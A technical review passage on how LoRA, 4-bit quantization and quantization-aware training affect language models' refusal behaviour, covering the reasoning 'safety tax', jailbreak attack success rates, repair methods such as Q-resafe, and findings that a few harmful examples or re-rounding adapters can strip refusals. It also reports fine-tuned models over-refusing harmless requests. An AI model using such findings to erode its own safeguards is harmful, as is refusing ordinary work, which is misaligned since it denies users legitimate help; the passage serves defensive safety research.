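Developers can also use LoRA for the safety training itself. They need this mainly for reasoning models, because teaching a chat model to write long chains of thought tends to weaken its refusals. They then add safety training as a last stage, which can damage the model's reasoning. Two studies from 2025 report that LoRA teaches refusal about as well as full fine-tuning and avoids most of this damage.

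### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the damage in *Safety Tax*. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model, for five passes through 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs every harmful question with the same short thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful replies |
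|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

A thousand short refusals cost the model more accuracy than its reasoning training had added. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax formally. If $J_r(\theta)$ is the reasoning score of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before safety training, the tax is

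$$\max\{0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\}$$

By this definition, a model that refuses to answer a maths problem pays the same tax as one that gets it wrong.

### LoRA on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights on DirectRefusal. DeepSeek had made these by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, with tests after every epoch. The safety score was the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 judged safe on 310 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The reasoning tests covered competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and two sets of programming tasks.

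Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much less accurate. With rank-4 LoRA, the best 7B checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on AIME and both programming tests, and fell slightly below it on GPQA. Their safety score was about 0.03 lower than after full fine-tuning, a difference of roughly nine requests out of 310. With LoRA, the 14B model became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned version, but had a small, persistent loss of reasoning ability. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful requests.

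The size of LoRA's advantage is less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, and picking the best of ten checkpoints inflates the result. Both methods also used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is two and a half times the rate Alderete and colleagues treated as conventional for full fine-tuning and a quarter of their conventional rate for LoRA. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's reasoning ability.

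Very little of the model has to change. On the 14B model, a rank-1 adapter was enough, and so was an adapter on only the up projection, the matrix that widens the vector inside each feed-forward block. Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked as well as adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA, while adapting only early or late layers did noticeably worse.

Raising the rank from 1 to 8 reduced reasoning accuracy only slightly, but at rank 64 the model was less accurate and less safe. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. The scaling factor $\alpha/r$ also fell from 4 at rank 4 to 0.25 at rank 64, which could have weakened the safety training but wouldn't explain the drop in accuracy.

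### Why a small rank might cost little

The theory treats each ability as a matrix, with the old and new abilities responding to inputs at right angles to each other. Full fine-tuning, run to its optimum, learns the new task perfectly but forgets the old one completely. Its loss on the old task is at least $C$, the loss of a model that lacks the ability altogether.

The forgetting comes from noise. Inputs for the new task vary slightly along the old directions, the old weights turn this variation into small errors, and full fine-tuning removes the errors by deleting the old weights. LoRA has only $r$ directions to spend. If the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them, and learning it reduces the loss more than deleting old weights would, only the surplus goes into deletion. Apart from terms that vanish with the noise, the loss on the old ability then satisfies

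$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} \;\le\; L_{\text{old}} \;\le\; C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{old}}$ is the rank of the old ability's matrix, and its effective dimension $d_{\text{old}}$ is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The lower bound means every surplus direction destroys at least $1/R_{\text{old}}$ of the old ability. If refusal needs one direction and reasoning uses 100 equally strong ones, a rank-4 adapter destroys 3% of the reasoning and a rank-64 adapter destroys 63%.

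A rank that is too small fails in another way, because the adapter can't represent the new task:

$$L_{\text{new}} \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{d_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

LoRA is therefore a good trade-off when the new task has few dimensions and the old ability has many. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit its update to a few dimensions by itself. In most layers of the 14B model, the update had an effective dimension between about 40 and 100.

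The theory describes the weights that training would eventually converge to, but real training stops much earlier. The paper's formula for gradient descent assumes a signal of size $s$ and noise of size $\sigma$. After $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a share $(1-2\eta\sigma^2)^t$ of the old weights remains, and the error in the new ones has shrunk to $(1-2\eta s^2)^t$ of its starting value. With $s$ = 1, $\sigma$ = 0.01 and $\eta$ = 0.25, the model learns the new task to within one part in a million in 20 steps and still has 99.9% of its old weights. Losing half of them would take about 14,000 steps. The actual runs lasted around 600 steps. The step counts aren't directly comparable, but the tax probably has a more direct cause than noise, such as refusal training that also affects answers to ordinary questions.

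Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA's advantage disappeared in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training. This would fit the theory if an ordinary chat model's skills have few dimensions, but larger chat models did benefit from LoRA in the second study.

### A detachable safety patch

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, propose LoRA adapters as safety patches that a developer can add to a finished chat model. Their safety data were about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies, and the mixed data added 12,000 ordinary examples. They compared supervised refusal training with DPO. Each cell of the table gives three percentages, in this order: the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak benchmark, accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), and accuracy on maths problems.

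| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 70.4 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 54.5 / 45.8 | 56.7 / 56.8 / 10.0 |
| Refusals, full, safety data | 0.1 / 67.2 / 60.4 | 0.1 / 9.3 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 6.3 / 0.4 |
| Refusals, full, mixed data | 16.3 / 68.8 / 61.4 | 15.3 / 63.4 / 42.0 | 29.4 / 55.5 / 14.4 |
| Refusals, LoRA, safety data | 7.8 / 69.5 / 70.2 | 0.5 / 53.5 / 45.6 | 7.2 / 53.4 / 12.6 |
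| DPO, full, safety data | 16.0 / 70.0 / 66.4 | 6.5 / 11.8 / 45.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 30.0 / 70.5 / 69.2 | 21.2 / 55.0 / 47.4 | 37.2 / 53.0 / 11.4 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.4 / 70.2 / 71.6 | 11.2 / 54.4 / 46.2 | 40.0 / 55.1 / 11.8 |

For refusal training, LoRA gives the best compromise in all three models. It blocks more attacks than full fine-tuning on mixed data, and it avoids the collapse that full fine-tuning on safety data caused in Llama and Mistral. A 14B Qwen model showed the same pattern. The full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 0.000001, a fiftieth of the rate Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, so a high learning rate can't be the only cause of the safety tax.

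With DPO, LoRA blocked fewer attacks than full fine-tuning on the same data in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost twice as many attacks succeeded with LoRA (29.4% against 16.0%), though its maths accuracy was five points higher. It seems more likely that LoRA learned less than that it learned safety without harming other abilities. Mou and colleagues didn't train LoRA on mixed data, which might still be the best way to train an adapter.

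They also tested patches in sequence, splitting the 15 types of jailbreak in the data into three groups and training on one group after another. Attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%, while MMLU fell by only 0.6 points in total. The sequence was convenient but less effective than training one adapter on all the data at once, which had reduced attack success to 7.8%.

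Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's low safety tax to its updates overlapping little with the original weights. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights, and the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, and the largest similarity among the thousands they compared would be about 0.07 by chance. LoRA's figure is therefore close to what an arbitrary update would give. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found less overlap with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though the difference was smaller. When they reduced LoRA's overlap further, the gains were modest and inconsistent, whereas they should have been larger if overlap were the main cause of the tax.

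Their activation measurements are more informative. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. The adapter seems to respond selectively to dangerous input, regardless of its angle to the original weights.

### Lost ability or refusal to answer

Lost knowledge alone cannot explain some of the scores in the table. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, but the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 9.3% and Mistral 6.3%. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it began with the correct letter, so a refusal scored zero even if the model knew the answer. When they read these models' replies, they found frequent refusals of harmless requests.

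The fully fine-tuned model also often refused to write code. The usual test program starts each reply with a sentence that introduces a working script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it forced the model to write code it would otherwise have refused to write. They suspect the sentence explains the high coding scores an earlier study reported for models after safety training. If so, much of the programming ability survived that training.

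Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The 7B version of s1.1 refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts before safety training and about half of them after full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. Repeating the maths test with the fully fine-tuned model's reply started with the first words of a normal chain of thought would show how much of the safety tax, the accuracy lost through safety training, comes from over-refusal. If accuracy returned, LoRA's advantage would lie mostly in keeping refusals from spreading to harmless questions.

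Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning accuracy to training text that is unlike the model's own. When they repeated the full fine-tuning with refusals the model had rewritten in its own words, average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.7%, compared with 18.5% after training on the original refusals. The safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5%. Huang and colleagues' earlier results hinted at this, since training a DeepSeek model on SafeChain, which came from another DeepSeek model, lowered its GPQA score by only one point. A developer can therefore avoid most of the loss without restricting the rank of the weight update.

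A preserved reasoning score also means little unless the model has learned to refuse. When Xie and colleagues trained an adapter with QLoRA on the original refusals, average reasoning accuracy stayed at 58.0%, but the safety score also stayed at its starting value of 38.3%. The model scored the same as the untrained model on three of the four safety tests and two of the four reasoning tests, so the adapter may not have been active in those tests. On the fourth safety test, harmful replies rose slightly, from 55.1% to 56.8%. With the rewritten refusals, the same set-up reached 98.7% safety and 59.2% reasoning accuracy.

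### From one refusal direction to low-rank safety

Xue and Mirzasoleiman motivate LoRA partly with the finding of Arditi and colleagues that a single direction mediates refusal. But that finding concerns activations, and it doesn't fix the rank of the weight change that teaches refusal. A rank-1 update adds

$$\Delta W x = b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

to a layer's output. It writes one vector $b$, in proportion to how strongly the input points along $a$. If the model already represents harmfulness along $a$ and refusal along $b$, one such link may be enough. If it doesn't, a rank-1 update has no room to build a new detector. Even "rank 1" means one link per adapted matrix, so an adapter on the up projections of a 48-layer model has 48 of them.

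Refusal also has more than one dimension. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions with up to five dimensions in every model tested, where any positive combination controlled refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute the eleven directions they found to a shared core of internal features plus others that shape the style of each kind of refusal. Both results are compatible with a small adapter, since five dimensions are still few.

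Teaching a model to refuse is easier than teaching it which requests to refuse. Xie and colleagues needed only ten DirectRefusal examples to raise the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that the training activated an ability the model already had. After training on ten harmful examples from another dataset, R1-ACT, the model accepted only 43.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It accepted 81.2% after training on the full 959 examples, which teach it to assess each request before answering. These runs show that this judgement needs different data, but because they used full fine-tuning, they don't show how many dimensions it has.

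If good judgement had an effective dimension of 20, a rank-1 adapter would miss at least 95% of it, according to the bound on $L_{\text{new}}$. Nobody has measured that dimension for judgement or honesty. The evidence so far on jailbreaks favours small adapters. Mou and colleagues' patch cut the success rate of attacks outside its training data to 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. But their 14B model did best at rank 16, whereas rank 1 was enough for Xue and Mirzasoleiman's plain requests. Jailbreaks may need more dimensions, or the two set-ups may have favoured different ranks.

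A low attack success rate could also come from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Mou and colleagues say WildJailbreak contains harmless prompts in jailbreak style, but they report only unsafe replies, not an over-refusal rate for the LoRA models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks and also didn't measure over-refusal. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* offers some reassurance. It reports that reasoning training masks a model's refusals without removing them, and that LoRA adapters on a few layers restored them in four reasoning models without harming reasoning. A talk on the same method, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, reports no significant rise in over-refusal.

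Neither of the two main studies compressed its models or fine-tuned them afterwards on an ordinary task. Mou and colleagues came closest to testing later training by applying successive patches, but each patch taught more refusals. A low-rank patch should survive 4-bit rounding at least as well as a scattered update of the same size, because its changes are coordinated across each layer. Later fine-tuning is the bigger risk, since another adapter of the same rank could cancel the patch exactly. Ordinary training data isn't designed to do that, but LoRA fine-tuning on harmless instructions has weakened refusals that developers taught by other means.

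## Training on 4-bit weights and training for low precision

With QLoRA, a developer rounds a model's weights to 4 bits and then trains an adapter on the rounded model. If the result refuses less than the original, the cause could be the rounding error, the limits of a low-rank adapter or the new training data. Quantization-aware training (QAT) makes the causes hard to separate too, because it also combines rounding with retraining. Few experiments change only one of these factors, but some algebra narrows down where refusals can be lost.

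### From the rounded base to the served model

Rounding the weights $W$ of an aligned 16-bit model to NF4 gives $Q(W) = W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. The adapter starts at zero, so any shift in refusal that $E$ causes is already present when training begins.

Training then changes only the adapter, which can learn around the rounding error but can remove very little of it. If the errors in a $d \times d$ layer are independent of each other, the best possible rank-$r$ correction cancels a share of about

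$$\frac{4r}{d}$$

of their total squared size. For a 4096 by 4096 layer and rank 16, that is 1.6%. The adapter can do more about the error's effect on particular inputs, but only where that effect raises the training loss. If rounding has pushed refusal margins towards compliance and the training data contain no harmful requests, no gradient pushes them back.

NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) describes two usual ways to run a trained QLoRA model, either keeping the adapter separate from the quantized weights or merging it into high-precision weights. Someone who wants a single 4-bit file can also merge the adapter and round the merged weights to 4 bits again.

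| How the developer serves the model | Weights | Change since training |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter kept separate | $Q(W) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | None |
| Merged into the rounded base, stored in bf16 | Nearly the same | bf16 rounding only |
| Merged into the original 16-bit base | $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ | $-E$ |
| Merged into the original base, then rounded | $Q(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA)$ | A somewhat different rounding error |
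| Merged into the rounded base, then rounded | $Q(Q(W) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA)$ | Most of the adapter can vanish |

Merging the adapter into the original base removes the rounding error, but this may not be an improvement, because the adapter was trained with that error present. Removing it moves every weight as far as rounding did, in the opposite direction. Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant when Kaya rounded it. If QLoRA training had partly offset that effect, merging into the original weights could leave the model more compliant than it was in training.

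*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, used NF4 QLoRA to train each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 ordinary instructions. It then merged the adapters into a bf16 base and tested the merged models. Testing after the merge was right, because the unmerged models' weights could have been different.

A developer could lose the most in the case shown in the table's last row. Every weight of the rounded base is already an NF4 grid value, so if the tool uses the same blocks, rounding again erases any update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values. In a block whose largest weight is 0.08, the closest NF4 values are about 0.0064 apart, so an update must exceed 0.0032 to change the stored weight. The LoRA updates that taught Masud and Shefa's students to like pandas were about 0.00007 per weight, about 45 times too small. A developer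 who taught refusals this way would end up with nearly the same 4-bit model as before training. With a different 4-bit format, most base weights would lie between the new grid's values, and more of the update would survive.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already rounded

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, trained LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ-quantized copy, using the same 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogues to summarise. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time against the 16-bit model and 83.7% against the quantized one. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of their replies at 4.82 and 4.80 respectively on a five-point scale. The quantized model also wrote slightly better summaries by ROUGE (44.4 against 41.2), so its lower attack success rate was not due to learning less during fine-tuning.

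The percentages fit a test of 520 prompts, so the gap is about 30 prompts. That is more than sampling noise would usually produce, but Le reports only one run of each kind, and at this level of harm the quantized model had little room to do worse. The result is evidence that quantizing the base model doesn't make deliberately harmful data more effective. It doesn't show what happens with harmless data, which is the more common case.

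The rest of Le's paper is mostly a plan. Le warns in the abstract that 4-bit QLoRA can substantially degrade safety, but bases this on earlier work. Le proposes using the dequantized 4-bit weights to identify which directions in the weights matter for safety, and keeping neurons tied to refusal at higher precision, but has tested neither idea.

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reaches the opposite conclusion from interpretability analyses, that quantized models lose substantially more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to rounding error, which causes an initial shift in safety and then distorts the optimization path.

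The initial shift is hard to dispute, at least for some builds. Testing the second part takes four measurements, because the starting points differ. If $H$ is the rate of harmful replies, the extra damage that fine-tuning does to a rounded model is

$$\left(H_{4}^{\,\text{tuned}} - H_{4}\right) - \left(H_{16}^{\,\text{tuned}} - H_{16}\right)$$

Le reports rates only for the two fine-tuned models. Untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat complies with almost no direct harmful requests, and if its GPTQ copy was nearly as strict, the extra damage from tuning on 4-bit weights is about minus 6 points. For the claim to hold in general, the extra damage would have to be positive across several models and training sets. It would also have to appear in the models' replies, because in earlier experiments on quantized models, internal measurements were a poor guide to how often a model refused.

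### Quantization-aware training and the data it uses

The most worrying report about QAT comes from Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), who tested 66 quantized versions of four models. According to Le, the versions made with training-based methods did particularly badly on safety, sometimes worse than uncensored models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) goes further, concluding from a review of earlier work that studies consistently show QAT harms safety, while the results for PTQ remain inconclusive.

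Kharinaev and colleagues count both QLoRA and the straight-through estimator as quantization-aware training (QAT). NVIDIA warns against equating QLoRA with QAT. QLoRA saves memory during training, whereas QAT prepares a model to run well after rounding.

The straight-through estimator supplies the approximate gradient that QAT needs. The program keeps an unrounded copy of each weight, runs the model on the rounded value, and applies the resulting gradient to the unrounded copy. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, write the update as

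$$w^{t+1} = w^{t} - \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Q(w^{t})}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Take the weight of 0.0234 from the first example, with a step of 0.01. The model runs on 0.02 until the hidden copy passes 0.025. If each update adds 0.00001, the rounded value stays put for 160 updates and then jumps to 0.03. In a simple linear model, Ichikawa and colleagues show that this kind of training can sit on a plateau for a long time before its error drops sharply.

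The procedure does not specifically target refusal. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient comes from the training text, so if that text contains no refusals, the model can lose its refusal behaviour with or without rounding. Le mentions both possible causes of Kharinaev and colleagues' result: forgetting of the earlier safety training and loss of precision in important weights.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited models they had trained at two precisions, which helps to tell these apart. They used QLoRA and LLM-QAT, a form of QAT that may change every weight, on sets of only ten examples. One set was harmless, and another paired harmful instructions with harmful replies. The table gives the attack success rate on harmful instructions after training. The original models' rates were 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

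| Model and method | Harmless data, 4-bit | Harmless data, 8-bit | Harmful data, 4-bit | Harmful data, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% | 71.2% | 65.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 18.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, QLoRA | 39.4% | 37.1% | 61.3% | 58.9% |

With harmless data, the 8-bit models were within 2.3 points of the 4-bit ones. This suggests that rounding error didn't cause most of the damage, since the 8-bit models' much finer steps should have kept them close to their originals. The choice of data made a far larger difference than the bit width. AQLM, a PTQ method that includes some fine-tuning, follows the same pattern. At 4 bits, attacks on the Llama model quantized with AQLM succeeded 18.5% of the time with harmless data and 77.4% with harmful data.

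This suggests that retraining is the main cause, but a fault in the chat format or the test set-up is a serious alternative explanation. Such a fault would also hurt both precisions equally, and ten ordinary examples are very few to raise compliance from 0.3% to 42%. Running the same training without rounding would have settled the matter, but Chen and colleagues didn't do this. The paper's text and table also disagree in places. For LLM-QAT on Llama with harmful data, for example, the figure is 83.7% in the text and 71.2% in the table.

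Chen and colleagues conclude that LLM-QAT preserves safety better than QLoRA because it adapts more parameters. The 4-bit QLoRA models also had the lowest AlpacaEval helpfulness scores of the four methods tested, so these runs may simply have changed the models more. Their claim that QLoRA does worse than AWQ, which involves no training, is less well supported. They tested AWQ with random sampling at a high temperature, where the unquantized Llama already complied 29.8% of the time. AWQ raised that to 42.4%, an increase of about 13 points, while QLoRA added 42 points to a baseline near zero.

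They also conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety than PTQ when the data are harmless, whereas Kharinaev and colleagues found the reverse. Evidently, knowing that a model was trained with QAT is of little use for predicting its safety unless one also knows the data and the training settings.

Retraining alone can weaken refusals, as LoRA training on harmless instructions did in Bach and colleagues' models without any rounding. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of this kind of damage to badly chosen settings. One fine-tuned model gave unsafe replies 16% of the time, and they lowered that share by changing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. QAT with settings chosen only for accuracy could do avoidable harm in the same way.

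QAT may have different effects when a model's own developer does it, since the developer has the original training data. Toeda's *Gemma 4 QAT Q4_0 vs PTQ Q4_K_M on an RTX 5070 Ti* compared two 4-bit versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B on 500 prompts that tested whether the model should verify a claim, add a date or decline to answer. The ordinary Q4_K_M build chose correctly 76.0% of the time and the QAT release 74.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. In this pair and a pair of larger models, only 23 to 32% of replies were identical between the two versions, though repeated runs of any one build matched exactly. This is the familiar pattern in which the text changes a lot but the decisions change little overall, although the tests barely cover refusal of harmful requests.

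### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers make the low-precision model the original release, so the model they test is the one they ship. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open reasoning models released this way. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. OpenAI post-trained the models with the expert weights already quantized to MXFP4. These weights make up 98% of the larger model's total and 91% of the smaller one's. The same post-training taught the models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, and OpenAI evaluated them in the same format.

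Running the released 4-bit files unchanged does not risk losing refusals that a 16-bit version had, because there is no such version. But the weights now sit exactly on a coarse grid, so rounding back to 4 bits after further training can erase small changes. An MXFP4 weight has a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, times a scale shared by 32 weights. A weight at 1 has to move by a quarter of its size before it rounds to a neighbour. Across the non-zero values, this threshold ranges from an eighth to a half of the weight's size, and light fine-tuning rarely moves weights that far. Since the scales are powers of two, a small change in the largest weight usually leaves the scale, and therefore the grid, unchanged.

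NVIDIA's ModelOpt team in effect tested this with a behaviour close to refusal. They converted gpt-oss-20b to bf16 and fine-tuned it on FalseReject, a dataset for reducing refusals of harmless requests. In a separate fine-tune, they taught the model to reason in languages other than English. They then converted each model back to MXFP4, either by plain rounding or with a further stage of quantization-aware training (QAT).

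| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Passes on harmless requests | Passes on multilingual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned, bf16 | 98% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 59% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned, then QAT, MXFP4 | 97% | 100% |

Plain rounding erased 39 of the 68 points (57%) that fine-tuning had gained on harmless requests, so the model went more than halfway back to refusing requests it had just learned to answer. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation for this loss, because the same rounding erased only 12% of the gain on multilingual reasoning.

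Part of the gain survived even if most updates to the experts vanished, probably because the conversion rounds only the feed-forward weights. The attention layers and token embeddings stay in 16 bits, so any fine-tuning changes there survive in full. Some of the larger expert updates will also have crossed a rounding threshold and changed the stored value. Counting the expert weights whose stored values changed would show how much the experts and the 16-bit weights each contributed.

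In this experiment, erasing the effect of fine-tuning made the model more cautious. But if a company fine-tuned gpt-oss to refuse an additional class of requests and then rounded the weights back to 4 bits, the same erasure would make the model comply with those requests again.

The QAT row also bears on Kharinaev and colleagues' finding, because the model trained with simulated rounding on data that taught the wanted behaviour and kept nearly all of it. So rounding during training doesn't by itself stop a model from keeping a trained pattern of refusals. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* reports that going straight to QAT gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning in 16 bits first and then running QAT at a small learning rate. However, neither NVIDIA article gives scores for harmful requests, and a model that answered everything would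 also pass the test on harmless ones.

### Reinforcement learning with a rounded sampler

Writing replies takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers may use a quantized copy for it while they update a more precise one. The replies then come from a slightly different model than the one in training. Let $\pi_q$ be the sampling copy, $\pi_\theta$ the training copy, and $S(y)$ how far reply $y$ scored above average. The correct update direction is

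$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_q(y)}\; S(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The fraction corrects for the difference between the copies, and leaving it out biases the training. It is a product over all the tokens in a reply, so small differences build up. If the two copies' log-probabilities typically differ by 0.02 per token, and these differences are independent, the total difference over 1,000 tokens is typically about $0.02\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.63$, so a typical reply's weight is off by a factor of nearly two.

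For refusals, the effect depends on which copy the developer ships. Suppose the 16-bit copy complies with 5% of harmful prompts and the 4-bit sampler with 1%. The sampler then produces a fifth as many harmful replies for training to penalise, so the 16-bit copy gets too little correction. If the developer ships the 4-bit copy, sampling from it is an advantage, because training scores the behaviour that users will see.

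The available comparison measures only ability, not safety. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on a 32-billion-weight model for 100 steps, once on an NF4 base and once on a bf16 base. It used GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question. The two versions performed about equally on five benchmarks. Mean accuracy rose from 47.5% before training to 52.5% with NF4 and 50.0% with bf16. Based on four results per version and the reported spread, the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the comparison rules out only a large effect.

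Results from a 14-billion-parameter model in the same study suggest that the type of update matters more than the precision. The model's accuracy rose by only 0.9 points with LoRA on an NF4 base, but fell by 23.6 points after full fine-tuning in bf16 and by 10.8 points in FP8. The bf16 run also lasted twice as long as the LoRA run, so the extra steps may explain some of its drop.

### Safety training done in 4 bits

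Researchers already use QLoRA to teach refusals, usually because they lack the memory for anything else, but they disagree about whether it makes training worse. *Suan* (2026) did its supervised safety training and DPO on NF4 models and assumed no loss in performance. *SHARD* (2026) ran DPO with ordinary LoRA on its smaller models but switched to QLoRA at 24 and 27 billion weights, accepting what it calls slightly lower training fidelity. Neither tested its assumption, and *SHARD*'s results can't separate the effect of precision from that of model size because both changed together. *EAGER* (2025), which runs DPO through QLoRA, maintains that DPO works poorly when applied directly to a quantized model and that adapters solve this. That supports using QLoRA over training the 4-bit weights themselves, but it doesn't show whether QLoRA matches LoRA on a 16-bit base.

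*LLM Safety Alignment*, a hobby project by LickyArc, comes closest to the missing comparison of QLoRA with LoRA. It trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to refuse. It used full fine-tuning, LoRA, QLoRA and learned prefixes, each with DPO and with an older reinforcement learning method. The project's summary compares the two training objectives but not the refusal rates of QLoRA and LoRA.

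No published study appears to have given the same safety training to 4-bit and 16-bit versions of one chat model and then compared refusals. There also seems to be no study that fine-tunes one aligned model on the same ordinary data with full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA and counts refusals after each. Mou and colleagues did the 16-bit half of the first comparison when they taught refusals by LoRA and by full fine-tuning on the same data. Repeating their LoRA runs on a 4-bit (NF4) base, with the learning rate tuned separately for each precision, would complete that comparison and require few resources.

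## Repairs, and what they show about the cause

Several groups have tried to restore lost refusals or prevent the loss, and their results also provide evidence about its cause. If restoring a few weights is enough, the damage was local. If a repair works by widening refusal margins, that supports the margin account. If ordinary safety training works as well as a specialised method, the specialised part is unnecessary. Most published results come from groups testing their own methods, and they seldom ran the controls that would distinguish these possibilities.

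### Restoring a chosen share of the weights

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to patch quantized models. It gives each prompt to both the 16-bit original and the quantized copy, then trains the copy using DPO, with the original's reply as the preferred one and the copy's own as the rejected one. It scores each weight's importance as $|w \cdot \partial \ell/\partial w|$ and updates only the top-scoring share. The table shows the result for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench is a general chat test scored from 1 to 10.

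| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues credit the selection of safety-critical weights, citing the 42.2% in the first row, but that figure comes from a model that received no patch. The safest model is the one in which every weight could change, so selection saves computing time without improving the repair. Safety also kept improving until about 60% of the weights were included, which suggests the damage isn't local. They didn't test a random 20% of the weights, which would have shown whether the scores matter.

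Plain DPO on the same kind of pairs worked as well as Q-resafe. It reduced attack success to 2.4% in a QLoRA model and 1.5% in an LLM-QAT model, compared with 2.4% and 1.6% for Q-resafe. DPO took 3.8 and 9.6 GPU hours, compared with 1.2 for Q-resafe. That time saving is uncertain, because Q-resafe also took 1.2 hours in the test above, which ran for one epoch instead of two.

The training prompts didn't have to be harmful either. The patched Llama still reached 1.8% with ordinary UltraChat conversations as its only training data. The damaged copy must therefore have kept the ability to refuse, since learning to imitate the original's answers to harmless questions was enough to make it refuse again.

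Part of the rise from 0.3% to 42% may reflect a change of prompt rather than damage from compression. The system prompt for models trained during compression told them to "always execute users' instructions", while the appendix describes testing the original models with prompts designed to produce safe replies. The original's 0.3% may have come from those safer prompts. The patched model presumably faced the "always execute" prompt too, so the repair would still be real.

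Q-resafe also looks resistant to harmful training data. Ten harmful examples raised attack success to 85.3% in the 4-bit QLoRA Llama but only to 13.5% in the one patched with Q-resafe. The comparison is unequal because Q-resafe uses only the prompts from the dataset and replaces the harmful answers with the original model's replies. The same experiment also shows that harmful data can do much of this damage without 4-bit rounding. Fine-tuning the 16-bit Llama on ten harmful examples raised its attack success to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.3%.

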